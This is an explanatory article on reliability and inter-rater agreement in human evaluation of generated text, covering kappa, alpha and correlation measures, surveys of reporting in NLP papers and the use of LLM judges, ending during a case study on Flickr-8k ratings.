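# Reliability and reporting in human evaluation of generated text

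## What reliability and agreement mean when people rate text

Natural language generation (NLG) is the automatic production of text, such as summaries, reports, questions or chatbot replies. Researchers who build NLG systems often test them through human evaluation, an experiment that measures the quality of a system's output by having people judge or use it. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reports little agreement on how to evaluate NLG systems, and especially high variation in how researchers run human evaluations.

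A typical experiment compares two systems. For example, a team has built a new summariser, A, and wants to know whether it beats an older one, B. The team picks 100 news articles at random and runs both systems on each, which gives 200 summaries, called items. Three raters (also called annotators, judges or coders) read every item without knowing which system wrote it. They rate each item on one quality criterion by answering a question such as "How fluent is this text?" on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The team then averages the 300 scores for each system. If A averages 4.1 and B averages 3.8, the team reports that A writes more fluent summaries.

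That claim depends on the reliability and validity of the scores. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If three other raters would have put B ahead, the gap of 0.3 reflects who happened to do the rating. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what researchers say it captures. If the raters gave long summaries high scores regardless of fluency, the gap may be repeatable but have little to do with fluency.

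Raters can therefore agree on the wrong thing. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) compare them to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both mistaken about what happened. In the summary experiment, the team might ask whether each summary is factually correct but forget to show the raters the original articles. Everyone could then give a 5 to a smooth, confident summary with the wrong death toll, because they would be judging its plausibility. In *Counting on Consensus*, an overview of agreement measures, James (2026) writes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. James also notes that large language models used as judges are often more consistent than human raters but may reproduce systematic biases.

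### Three kinds of reliability

Much of the theory comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other material. Klaus Krippendorff, who worked in that field, distinguished three kinds of reliability, which Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, carry over to NLG:

- Stability: the same rater gives the same item the same score on a later occasion.
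- Reproducibility: different raters, working independently from the same instructions, arrive at the same scores.
- Accuracy: the raters' scores match a trusted standard.

Inter-rater agreement, which many papers call inter-annotator agreement (IAA), is the degree to which different raters give the same item the same score, and it measures reproducibility. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks evidence of reproducibility above evidence of stability, since raters who waver from day to day will also disagree with one another. Evidence of accuracy is stronger still, but it needs a trusted standard, which is rare. Amidei and colleagues point out that mostly no such standard exists for criteria such as relevance or usefulness. People have often confused these ideas. For example, Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) cite the manual for a dialogue-labelling scheme, which wrongly describes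 an agreement coefficient as a check on "labelling accuracy".

Agreement is evidence of reproducibility only if the raters work alone, follow written instructions, and are the sort of people another team could recruit. Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when researchers choose close acquaintances as raters, train them without documenting the training, or let them settle doubtful cases by discussion. Agreement can easily be inflated this way when members of a lab rate their own summaries. They may agree because they know things about the project that a stranger with the same instructions would not.

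### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, researchers usually calculate the share of rater pairs that agree on each text. If two of three raters accept a text and one rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that text is 0.33. The overall figure is the average across texts.

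Percent agreement includes the agreement that raters would reach by guessing, which varies from study to study. Two raters who pick labels at random will agree on about half the items if there are two labels and about a third if there are three. A scale with fewer labels therefore yields a higher figure even if the raters' judgment is no better. The figure also rises when one label is much more common than the others.

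Kappa is a family of coefficients that correct for this. The general formula is

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the observed proportion of agreement and P(E) is the proportion expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the agreement found beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that anyone could have found beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

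Here is a case where the correction changes everything. Two raters judge 100 texts as acceptable or not, with these results:

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 texts, so P(A) is 0.90. Each rater accepts 95 texts and rejects 5. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have accepted a given text with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and both would have rejected it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. P(E) is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Agreement of 90% turns out to be slightly worse than chance. (The 95-to-5 split comes from Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, by way of Artstein and Poesio.)

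If the labels had been evenly spread, with 45 texts accepted by both raters, 45 rejected by both and the same ten disagreements, percent agreement would still have been 90%, but chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.80.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low value, though some researchers call it a paradox. Reliable raters can tell the categories apart, but when one category is very common, people can agree most of the time without doing so. Reliability then depends on whether they agree on the rare label. In the table, each rater rejected five texts, but they never rejected the same one. If they had rejected four texts in common and one more each, percent agreement would have risen only to 98%, while kappa would have risen to 0.79. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives a more lopsided case, a search for about 200 relevant words in a text of more than 19,000. Two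 people who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the words.

Evaluations of good systems are likely to produce skewed data of this sort, because most of the output is acceptable. If nearly all the texts are acceptable, raters who accept nearly everything will usually be right, so a low kappa does not mean that most of the labels are wrong. But these labels provide no evidence that the raters can spot bad texts, which may be the evaluation's only purpose.

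"Kappa" can mean different coefficients, which differ mainly in how they estimate P(E), the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa takes two raters and uses each rater's own label frequencies. Fleiss' kappa takes any number of raters and pools all their labels into a single distribution. It extends an older two-rater coefficient, Scott's pi, which is one reason the names are confusing. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information and agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. By Cohen's method, P(E) is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.348. When the labels are pooled, 35% of them are "statement", so P(E) is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and the coefficient is 0.341.

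The gap between the two methods is tiny and usually shrinks as the number of raters grows, so the argument is about principle. At the same level of observed agreement, Cohen's method gives a higher kappa to two raters with different habits than to two with the same habits. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject Cohen's kappa for reliability work on this ground, since a systematic difference between raters is itself a form of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio are less critical of kappa, but they also recommend a pooled coefficient when the aim is to learn whether other raters would reproduce the result. In the 100-text example, both raters accept 95 texts, so the two methods give the same value.

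### Alpha and the kind of scale

Both of these kappas count every disagreement equally. On a five-point fluency scale, a 4 against a 5 does as much damage as a 1 against a 5. Whether that is reasonable depends on the level of measurement, meaning what the labels tell us beyond "same" or "different":

- Nominal data are categories without any order, such as types of error in a summary.
- Ordinal data have an order but no fixed distances. "Good" is better than "fair", though nobody can say by how much.
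- Interval data have equal steps, as degrees of temperature do. A team that averages scores from 1 to 5 is treating them as interval data, whether or not it says so.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle all of these. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. If scores for the same item differ as much on average as scores drawn at random from the pool, the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 1 and alpha is 0.

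The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a function for each kind of data. For nominal data, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For interval data, it is the squared difference, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 1, and the distance between 1 and 5 is 16. For ordinal data, it depends on how many ratings fall on the ranks between the two scores. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each rater sees only some of the items.

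For the 100 texts, nominal alpha is about −0.05, the same as kappa to two decimals. Hayes and Krippendorff state that nominal alpha for two raters approaches Scott's pi, the pooled coefficient, as the amount of data grows, so James's description of it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa isn't quite right.

The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles about an election portrayed the challenger's chances, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). The ratings give an alpha of 0.76 when treated as ordinal data, but 0.48 when treated as nominal data. Most of the disagreements were only one step apart, and the nominal calculation treats all disagreements as equal. The opposite mistake is to number unordered categories and treat the numbers as quantities, which creates meaningless distances between the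 categories.

Even a well-chosen coefficient can be high overall when raters barely agree on part of the data. Artstein reports an experiment in which four raters scored the replies of a question-answering character for coherence, from 1 to 5. The character gave direct answers when the software matched the question with high confidence, and evasive, off-topic replies otherwise. Alpha was 0.786 over all the replies and 0.794 for the direct answers, but only 0.097, close to chance, for the evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The overall figure was high because the raters agreed that evasive replies generally deserved low scores and that most direct answers deserved high ones. They did not agree on which evasive replies were better, so their scores would have been of little use for improving those replies.

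All these coefficients concern whether raters give the same score, unlike correlation coefficients, a rival measure of whether raters' scores rise and fall together.

### What counts as enough agreement

When a paper does report a coefficient, which is uncommon in NLG, readers still need some way to judge it. Two scales are in wide use. One comes from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, and the other from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Set side by side, they look like this:

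| Coefficient | Landis and Koch's label | Krippendorff's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Discard |
| 0–0.20 | Slight | Discard |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Discard |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Discard |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Discard below 0.67; tentative conclusions from 0.67 |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Good |

A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on one scale but low enough on the other to justify discarding the data. Authors who choose a scale after seeing their result can therefore pick the one that makes their agreement look better.

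Neither set of boundaries follows from the mathematics. Landis and Koch wrote their labels for a worked example about two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" in the same passage. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows that the statistician Douglas Altman later kept nearly the same ranges but changed "slight" to "poor" and "substantial" to "good". Krippendorff's cut-offs came from experience in content analysis, where correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability fell below 0.8. According to Artstein and Poesio, the original description of the 0.67 boundary was very cautious, and by 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Computational linguists adopted both numbers anyway. After reviewing a decade of their use, Artstein and Poesio concluded that deciding what level of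 reliability is adequate for a given purpose is "little more than a black art".

Sampling error also makes it harder to tell which side of a threshold a score falls on. For the 40 election articles, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated that the true ordinal alpha probably lay between 0.71 and 0.81, a range that includes the 0.8 threshold. A test against chance does not help much, because raters can agree significantly more often than chance and still disagree too often for the data to be useful. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on what the scores are for. Ratings good enough to separate readable text from gibberish may be too noisy to support a claim that one summariser beats another by 0.3 points.

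## What surveys of published papers found

Readers can judge a set of ratings only if the authors report how they collected them. Since 2019, several teams have measured how often authors do this by checking large numbers of papers against a fixed list of questions, such as how many raters took part and whether the authors measured agreement. In this section, "coders" means the people who answer these questions, as distinct from the raters in the papers. The coders' answers describe what authors reported, which may be less than what the authors did.

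### How often authors report agreement

Amidei and colleagues surveyed papers from specialist NLG conferences from 2008 to 2018. They kept 135 papers with human evaluations for which agreement could be calculated. They excluded, for example, studies that relied on open questions or on an author looking over the output. Only 24 of the 135 (18%) reported agreement.

Even those 24 were often hard to interpret. Almost none gave the number of items used to calculate the coefficient, and few stated whether the raters had worked independently. Only five referred to a scale for interpreting the result. Nine used a coefficient that didn't suit the data, such as Fleiss' kappa for interval scores. Fleiss' kappa ignores the size of a disagreement. Authors rarely described the kind of data they had, so Amidei and colleagues inferred it from the statistics in each paper. The count of nine depends on this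 method, which they call imperfect.

The values themselves were mostly low:

| Coefficient | Average | Lowest | Highest | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 7 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Kappa, type not stated | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Pearson's r | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2 |
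| Kendall's W | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 |

(Four papers used two coefficients, so the last column adds up to 28. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Pearson's r is a correlation coefficient, and Kendall's W does a similar job for rankings.)

The averages are rough because each row covers so few papers. Percent agreement, which does not correct for chance, has the highest average. Every average for kappa or alpha is below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.67. Amidei and colleagues conclude that this standard does not suit NLG well, and they want authors to report correlation alongside agreement.

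Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed 89 papers published in 2018 at INLG, a conference specialising in NLG, and ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The survey's other percentages imply that about 50 of these papers had a human evaluation. Of those, 12.5%, or about six papers, reported agreement, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Only 55% gave the number of raters, 18% described who the raters were, and 33% reported a statistical test. Among papers that reported the numbers, the median was four raters and 100 items. An extended journal version, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), links the team's advice on good practice to the stages of a study, from planning to release.

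### One name for many criteria

Readers need to know what raters were rating, as well as how many raters there were and how much they agreed. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, tried to establish this for NLG research. They started with all 578 papers published at INLG and its European counterpart, ENLG, between 2000 and 2019. They searched these for signs of a human evaluation, which left 217 papers, and then read more closely, which left 165. Because many of these papers assessed several criteria, the team counted each criterion separately, for a total of 478 evaluations.

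Of the 478 evaluations, 279 were published without a definition of the criterion, 311 without the question raters were asked, and 98 without even a name for the criterion. The coders had to use the remaining information to work out what the raters had judged. They then grouped evaluations that seemed to measure the same thing and gave each group a standard name, which reduced 204 different names to 71 criteria.

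Authors used different names for the same criterion and the same name for different criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, the most of any term, although the count may be 14 because the published list contains one mixture twice. Some authors used it to mean grammaticality, some readability, some how human the text seemed, and some a mixture. "Readability" had ten meanings and "coherence" had eight.

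This undermines comparisons between papers. Suppose one team reports a fluency score of 4.1 for its summariser and another reports 3.8 for a different one. If the first team asked "Is this text grammatical?" and the second asked "Could a person have written this?", the scores don't show which summariser is better. Averaging fluency scores across papers would mix answers to different questions. If neither team printed its question, a reader can't discover the problem, and anyone who wants to repeat the evaluation has to guess what to ask. Two teams may also have measured the same thing under different names, so nobody compares their results.

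A question can be ambiguous even when the paper prints it. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that combined two or more criteria, such as "How grammatical and readable is this text?" If a text has perfect grammar but tangled sentences, a rater who gives more weight to readability might score it 2, while one who gives more weight to grammar might score it 4. Their scores would differ even if they agreed on how grammatical and how readable the text was.

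The count of 71 criteria depends on the coders' judgment, and the coders did not agree well. Howcroft and colleagues tested their scheme twice, each time on ten papers from outside the survey. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, giving partial credit when two coders chose overlapping sets of criteria. In the first test, alpha for the choice of criterion was 0.20. After the team rewrote the guidelines, it was 0.12 for nine coders working alone, 0.19 for four pairs who had settled on joint answers, and 0.25 for the five coders who agreed most with everyone else. The last figure overstates agreement because the team picked those five for their agreement. The team then revised the guidelines again and coded all 165 papers without a third test.

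Howcroft and colleagues attribute the low agreement values partly to missing information in the papers, and partly to the fact that coders could match one name to several criteria, which made full agreement harder. Both explanations are plausible, but the count of 71 is still one team's estimate, and another team could easily have counted 50 or 100 in the same papers. The 15 meanings of "fluency" are uncertain for the same reason, since two coders who read similar descriptions differently would add an extra meaning. The counts of missing definitions and questions are more certain because coders only had to check whether the text was there.

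### What recent papers leave out

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest hand-coded survey of recent work. It covers 284 papers from ACL and related conferences in 2024 and 2025, each with a human evaluation of longer generated text, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. The coders looked for 20 details in each paper and gave credit for any information, without judging whether it was enough. The median paper reported 7 of the 20, and only five papers reported more than 13.

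Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most papers to report 15 or 16. The rates varied widely:

| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Quality criteria | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Reason for choosing the criteria | 52% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
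| Number of items used to calculate agreement | 17% |
| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | 10% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The share of papers that reported agreement between raters rises to 51% if we count only papers that reported more than one rater.

A power analysis calculates, before a study, how many ratings a team needs to detect a difference of a given size. Without one, a team that finds no difference between two summarisers can't easily tell whether the two are equally good or the study was too small. Papers that reported their numbers of items and raters had a median of 170 items and three raters, but sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, and Mei and colleagues found no consistent way of choosing them.

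A missing detail does not prove bad practice. A team may have trained its raters for a week and cut the description to fit a page limit. Some details may not apply, as when raters discuss each item until they agree on an answer and there are no independent scores to compare. Omission is stronger evidence for some details than for others. Authors who had run a power analysis would probably mention it, so finding none in 284 papers is decent evidence that hardly anyone runs one. A missing description of rater training is much weaker evidence that there was none. Reporting a detail doesn't prove good practice either, since a paper with an alpha of 0.10 counts the same as one with 0.90.

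Mei and colleagues' coders also disagreed at times. On yes-or-no questions about five test papers, the contributing coders matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. A sample paragraph later in the paper, meant as a model of good reporting, gives these figures as 73% and 0.54. Differences of a few percentage points between details therefore mean little, though coding errors are very unlikely to explain the gap between 98% and 10%.

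### Model evaluation compared with dataset building

Researchers also ask people to label data for other purposes, such as marking posts as hateful or harmless to train a classifier. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, compared this kind of labelling with human evaluation. They searched titles and abstracts from ACL and related venues for terms such as "human evaluation" and "annotator", and extracted 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. That was too many to code by hand, so they used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. On 41 hand-coded papers, the model's average alpha against the agreed human answers was 0.61, close to the human coders' alpha of 0.59 with one another, though neither figure is high.

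For each task, the team calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Tasks that evaluated a model's output scored lower than tasks that built a dataset throughout the period. In model evaluations, researchers more often left out how they recruited, trained and paid raters, and how they checked the ratings. One possible reason is that other researchers will use a dataset, so its authors expect questions about the labels. An evaluation is often a few paragraphs near the end of a paper about something else, though those paragraphs may contain the paper's main claim, that the new system is better than the old one.

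### Why the percentages don't form a trend

It is tempting to line up the figures for agreement and conclude that reporting has more than doubled:

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Amidei and colleagues | NLG papers from 2008–2018 that could have measured it | 18% |
| van der Lee and colleagues | Papers with a human evaluation at two 2018 conferences | 12.5% |
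| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Rating and labelling tasks, 2018–2021 | 34% |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Rating and labelling tasks, 2022–2025 | 42% |
| Mei and colleagues | Papers evaluating longer text, 2024–2025 | 46% |

The rows count different things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues include dataset building, where measuring agreement has been common for longer, and their search favoured papers that mention human raters prominently. That may be why their figure for 2018–2021 is so far above the 12.5% for 2018. But they also count tasks with a single rater as not reporting agreement, which lowers their figure. Amidei and colleagues tried to exclude such cases.

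(The 34% and 42% come from dividing the number of tasks with a named coefficient by all tasks in the period. The percentages printed in the appendix are different because a task with two coefficients counts twice. The same appendix lists an agreement value as reported for over 99% of tasks, which can't be right when more than half have no named coefficient.)

The figures for other details depend heavily on definitions. Mei and colleagues found information about recruitment in 35% of papers, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues found it in 90% of tasks. Mei and colleagues looked for the platform that supplied the raters, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues accepted any description of the source, including "students" or "the authors". They also report that 86.5% of tasks had information about raters' expertise, but this includes about 40% of tasks that the model classed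 as needing no special expertise. Those papers may contain nothing about expertise.

Comparisons within one survey are safer because the definitions stay the same. The rise from 34% to 42% is therefore better evidence of improvement than the rise from 12.5% to 46%, though the mix of papers also changed over the period. Amidei and colleagues also saw a sign of improvement, because 16 of the 24 papers they found with agreement figures appeared in 2016–2018. But NLG conferences were also publishing more human evaluations by then, so the count could have grown even if authors were no more likely to report agreement.

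### Did the 2022 checklist help?

In 2022, ACL conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, a set of questions for authors about their data, human raters and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved as a result. They fitted a line to the scores from before 2022, extended it forward, and compared it with the later scores. If the checklist had a strong effect, scores should have jumped in 2022 or started to climb faster.

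Scores rose from 2018 to 2021, moved up slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The growing number of model evaluations, which tend to have less detail, does not explain the slowdown, because scores for dataset building levelled off at about the same time.

Papers reported some details more often in 2022–2025 than in 2018–2021. The share of tasks with instructions complete enough to reuse rose from 20% to 40%, and the share with a reported total number of raters rose from 49% to 68%. These figures are four-year averages, so they include the improvement that was already under way. Papers reported other details less often. For example, the share of tasks with a reported number of raters per item fell from 69% to 63%.

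This is weak evidence that the checklist failed. Four years is a short period for projecting a trend, and there was no comparable group of conferences without a checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also note that the checklist was based on a 2021 one from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so some authors may have changed their habits early. The venues converged after 2022, which could mean that the checklist helped standardise reporting without raising the average much.

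### Human ratings as a check on LLM judges

Researchers increasingly use LLM judges, large language models that score outputs in place of human raters. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract information from 3,334 NLG papers published between 2020 and 2025. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 but in 46% in 2025. The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Mei and colleagues' counts show a similar decline among EMNLP papers on longer text, from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

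After allowing for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 28% more likely to include a human evaluation than papers without one, so LLM judges have not simply replaced people. Some of these evaluations check the judge. In 2025, 16% of all the papers, or about a third of those that used an LLM judge, compared it with human ratings. Mei and colleagues found that people and models rated the same criteria in 4% of papers at EMNLP in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The rise and fall are hard to interpret because a language model coded the papers and matched human coders only 76% of the time on this question.

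The quality of human ratings matters more when they are used to check another measure, such as an LLM judge. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues' coders checked by hand, LLM judges' scores typically correlated with human scores at around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. The judges may be bad at assessing these criteria, or the human scores may be so noisy that even a very good judge would correlate poorly with them. To tell which, a reader needs to know how much the human raters agreed with each other. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used people to check LLM judges.

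### Chatbot papers

Chatbot papers mostly appear in these surveys as part of a larger sample. Howcroft and colleagues' sample included 21 papers on generating dialogue turns. Dialogue was the largest group in Mei and colleagues' survey, with 40 of the 284 papers. As in the survey overall, these papers usually reported the criteria, the number of raters and the number of items, but reported other details much less often. With chatbots, even the number of items can be unclear, since "100 samples" could mean 100 replies or 100 whole conversations.

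In Yang and colleagues' survey, 26% of papers were about dialogue, and these were 16% more likely than others to include a human evaluation, after the same adjustments. Coherence was a common criterion, and engagingness and appropriateness were the most distinctive of dialogue. Ratings of fluency became much less common, probably because modern chatbots are nearly always fluent. Helpfulness and avoiding toxic language were more prominent criteria in evaluations by LLM judges than in human evaluations.

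## Whether low agreement makes ratings unreliable

Most agreement values in NLG papers are below Krippendorff's standard, but Amidei and colleagues argue that raters can disagree often and still be reliable, as long as they disagree in a consistent way. Correlation coefficients are meant to measure this consistency.

### Why careful raters disagree

The argument grew out of a failed attempt to eliminate disagreement. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) describes experiments in which raters judged questions about short passages of text, and Amidei's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2021), gives the details. The experiments covered 100 questions over four rounds. After each round, the raters discussed their disagreements and the team rewrote the guidelines.

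The rewriting helped only a little. Grammar and fluency were a single criterion in the first two rounds, and raters disagreed about it on 46% of the questions in the first round and 40% in the second. The team then split the criterion in two. In the third round, raters disagreed about grammar on only 16% of the questions, but about fluency on 43%.

Many of the disagreements had reasonable causes. Raters who knew the television programme *Doctor Who* could understand "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" despite its scrambled grammar, but the others could not. Some British raters found "what city" awkward and wanted "which city". One passage gave the place where a French Bible was printed, and raters disagreed about whether this answered a question about where it was published.

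From cases like these, Amidei and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Readers differ in taste, knowledge and assumptions, so two careful raters can score the same text differently without either being wrong.
2. Better guidelines can't remove these differences. Guidelines that force raters to agree may end up rewarding text that is less like natural human language.
3. Agreement coefficients nevertheless treat every such difference as a loss of reliability.
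4. A strict rater and a lenient one may still put the texts in the same order, in which case one rater's scores predict the other's.
5. Low agreement is therefore acceptable if correlation is high. If both are low, something is probably wrong with the ratings.

The experiments support the first step better than the second. Some of the disagreements were plain mistakes, such as failing to notice that a question called the Palace of the Four Winds the "Palace of Four Windows". Amidei classes this as a difference in attention to detail, which guidelines supposedly can't remove, but a second look at the question would have removed it. Researchers can also partly control differences in knowledge by recruiting raters who resemble the intended readers. And four rounds by one team can't rule out that other guidelines would have worked better.

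### What correlation leaves out

Krippendorff's 1980 textbook gives the standard objection to using correlation in this way. Correlation measures how well one rater's scores, Y, fit a straight line based on the other's, X (Y = a + bX), but agreement requires Y = X. Correlation therefore does not detect a constant gap between raters (a) or a difference in how widely they spread their scores (b).

Suppose one rater gives four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although the raters never give the same summary the same score. Chance agreement is 3 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.1875, because both raters use the scores 2, 3 and 4, each for a quarter of the summaries. Cohen's kappa is then (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or about −0.23.

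The same scores look perfect by one measure and worse than chance by the other. Other coefficients fall in between:

| Coefficient | Value for the four summaries |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.73 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
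| Pearson's correlation | 1 |

Kappa is so low because it counts ratings that differ by one point as full disagreement, whereas alpha counts them as partial disagreement.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items. It is common in psychology and medicine but, according to James, less so in NLP. The absolute-agreement version, unlike the consistency version, counts differences in raters' strictness as error. Reporting both is useful because the gap between them shows how much of the disagreement is due to strictness. If both are low, the raters disagree about which texts are better, and adjusting for strictness will not fix that.

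### When strictness changes the result

Whether strictness matters depends on who rates what. Take the two summarisers from the start, where A is better than B by 0.3 points. One rater is strict, and the other gives every summary one point more:

| | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Lenient rater | 4.6 | 4.3 |

If both raters score both systems, A averages 4.1 and B averages 3.8. The difference in strictness cancels out, so the gap of 0.3 is correct. But if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, the averages are 3.6 and 4.3, and B, the worse system, scores 0.7 higher. Correlation between the raters can't reveal the problem because they scored no items in common.

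Many crowdsourced studies fall between these two designs, with each rater scoring a random share of the texts. Differences in strictness then cancel out on average, but they add noise to any one study. They don't cancel out when researchers compare scores across papers or claim that an average of 4.1 is good in itself. Even when every rater scores every system, they may not cancel out near the ends of the scale. If the strict rater gives two texts a 4 and a 5, the lenient rater can only give both a 5, and the difference between the texts disappears.

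Amidei and colleagues are right that a rater's strictness need not spoil a comparison, but researchers still can't ignore it, as Krippendorff argues. Their disagreement matters less in practice if researchers report which raters scored which systems.

### Three case studies

To test the idea on real ratings, Amidei and colleagues compared kappa with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a correlation coefficient for ordered categories. To calculate gamma, take every possible pair of items and check whether the two raters put them in the same order. Then

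γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that the raters put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Gamma is 1 if they never reverse a pair and −1 if they always do. The calculation leaves out any pair to which either rater gave equal scores. With more than two raters, the team averaged gamma over all pairs of raters.

Here is what they found:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Gamma |
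|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | 10 questions about two passages | 7 | Below 0.67 on average | Above 0.5 on average, and above 0.7 for native speakers |
| Flickr-8k | 5,822 image descriptions | 3 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| QG-STEC | Questions written by four systems, in batches of 7 to 158 | 6, two per question | Mostly low | Mostly above 0.5 |

In each case study, the ratings seem unreliable when measured by kappa but fine when measured by gamma. Amidei and colleagues conclude that the raters were consistent with one another despite their differences, but the case studies are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

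In the pilot study, three native English speakers judged whether each question was fluent, yes or no. Their kappa was below 0.4, but their gamma was 1. One of them was stricter than the other two and never accepted a question that either of them rejected. The four non-native speakers had a gamma of only 0.27.

With ten yes-or-no answers, a gamma of 1 is easy to get. Suppose a strict rater accepts three questions and a lenient rater accepts eight. If the lenient rater's eight include all three of the strict rater's, gamma is 1. If they include only two of the three, gamma drops to −0.5. Two raters who picked their three and eight questions at random would get a gamma of 1 about 47% of the time. A perfect result among three raters is less likely to be luck, but with only ten questions it could still be.

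The QG-STEC ratings come from a 2010 competition for systems that turn sentences into questions. Raters scored the questions on five criteria, including relevance, ambiguity and type. One pair of raters had a gamma of −1 for question type, which lowered their average. Amidei and colleagues note that the average would be 0.72 without the minus sign. The minus sign matters because it means each rater preferred the questions the other marked down. One rater's scores would still predict the other's, but researchers would learn little about the questions by averaging the two.

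It's also possible that this pair of raters hardly disagreed. The two raters in the earlier example of 100 texts agreed 90% of the time, but their gamma is −1 because they never rejected the same text. That value depends on just 25 of the 4,950 possible pairs of texts, because in all the others at least one rater gave both texts the same score. Question type also had only two possible scores, so a few unusual questions could have had the same effect.

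Correlation was more useful here for spotting unusual raters. On the variety criterion, two of the six raters correlated poorly with colleagues who correlated well with one another. Amidei and colleagues advise caution with those two raters' scores. A single kappa for all six raters would not have shown which ones differed from the rest.

**Flickr-8k** is by far the largest of the three datasets, and its gamma of 0.98 is the strongest evidence for the argument. Three experts scored how well a sentence described a photograph, from 1 to 4. Whenever their scores differed, the second rater scored higher than the first, and the third scored higher than the second. Amidei and colleagues interpret this as a difference in strictness.

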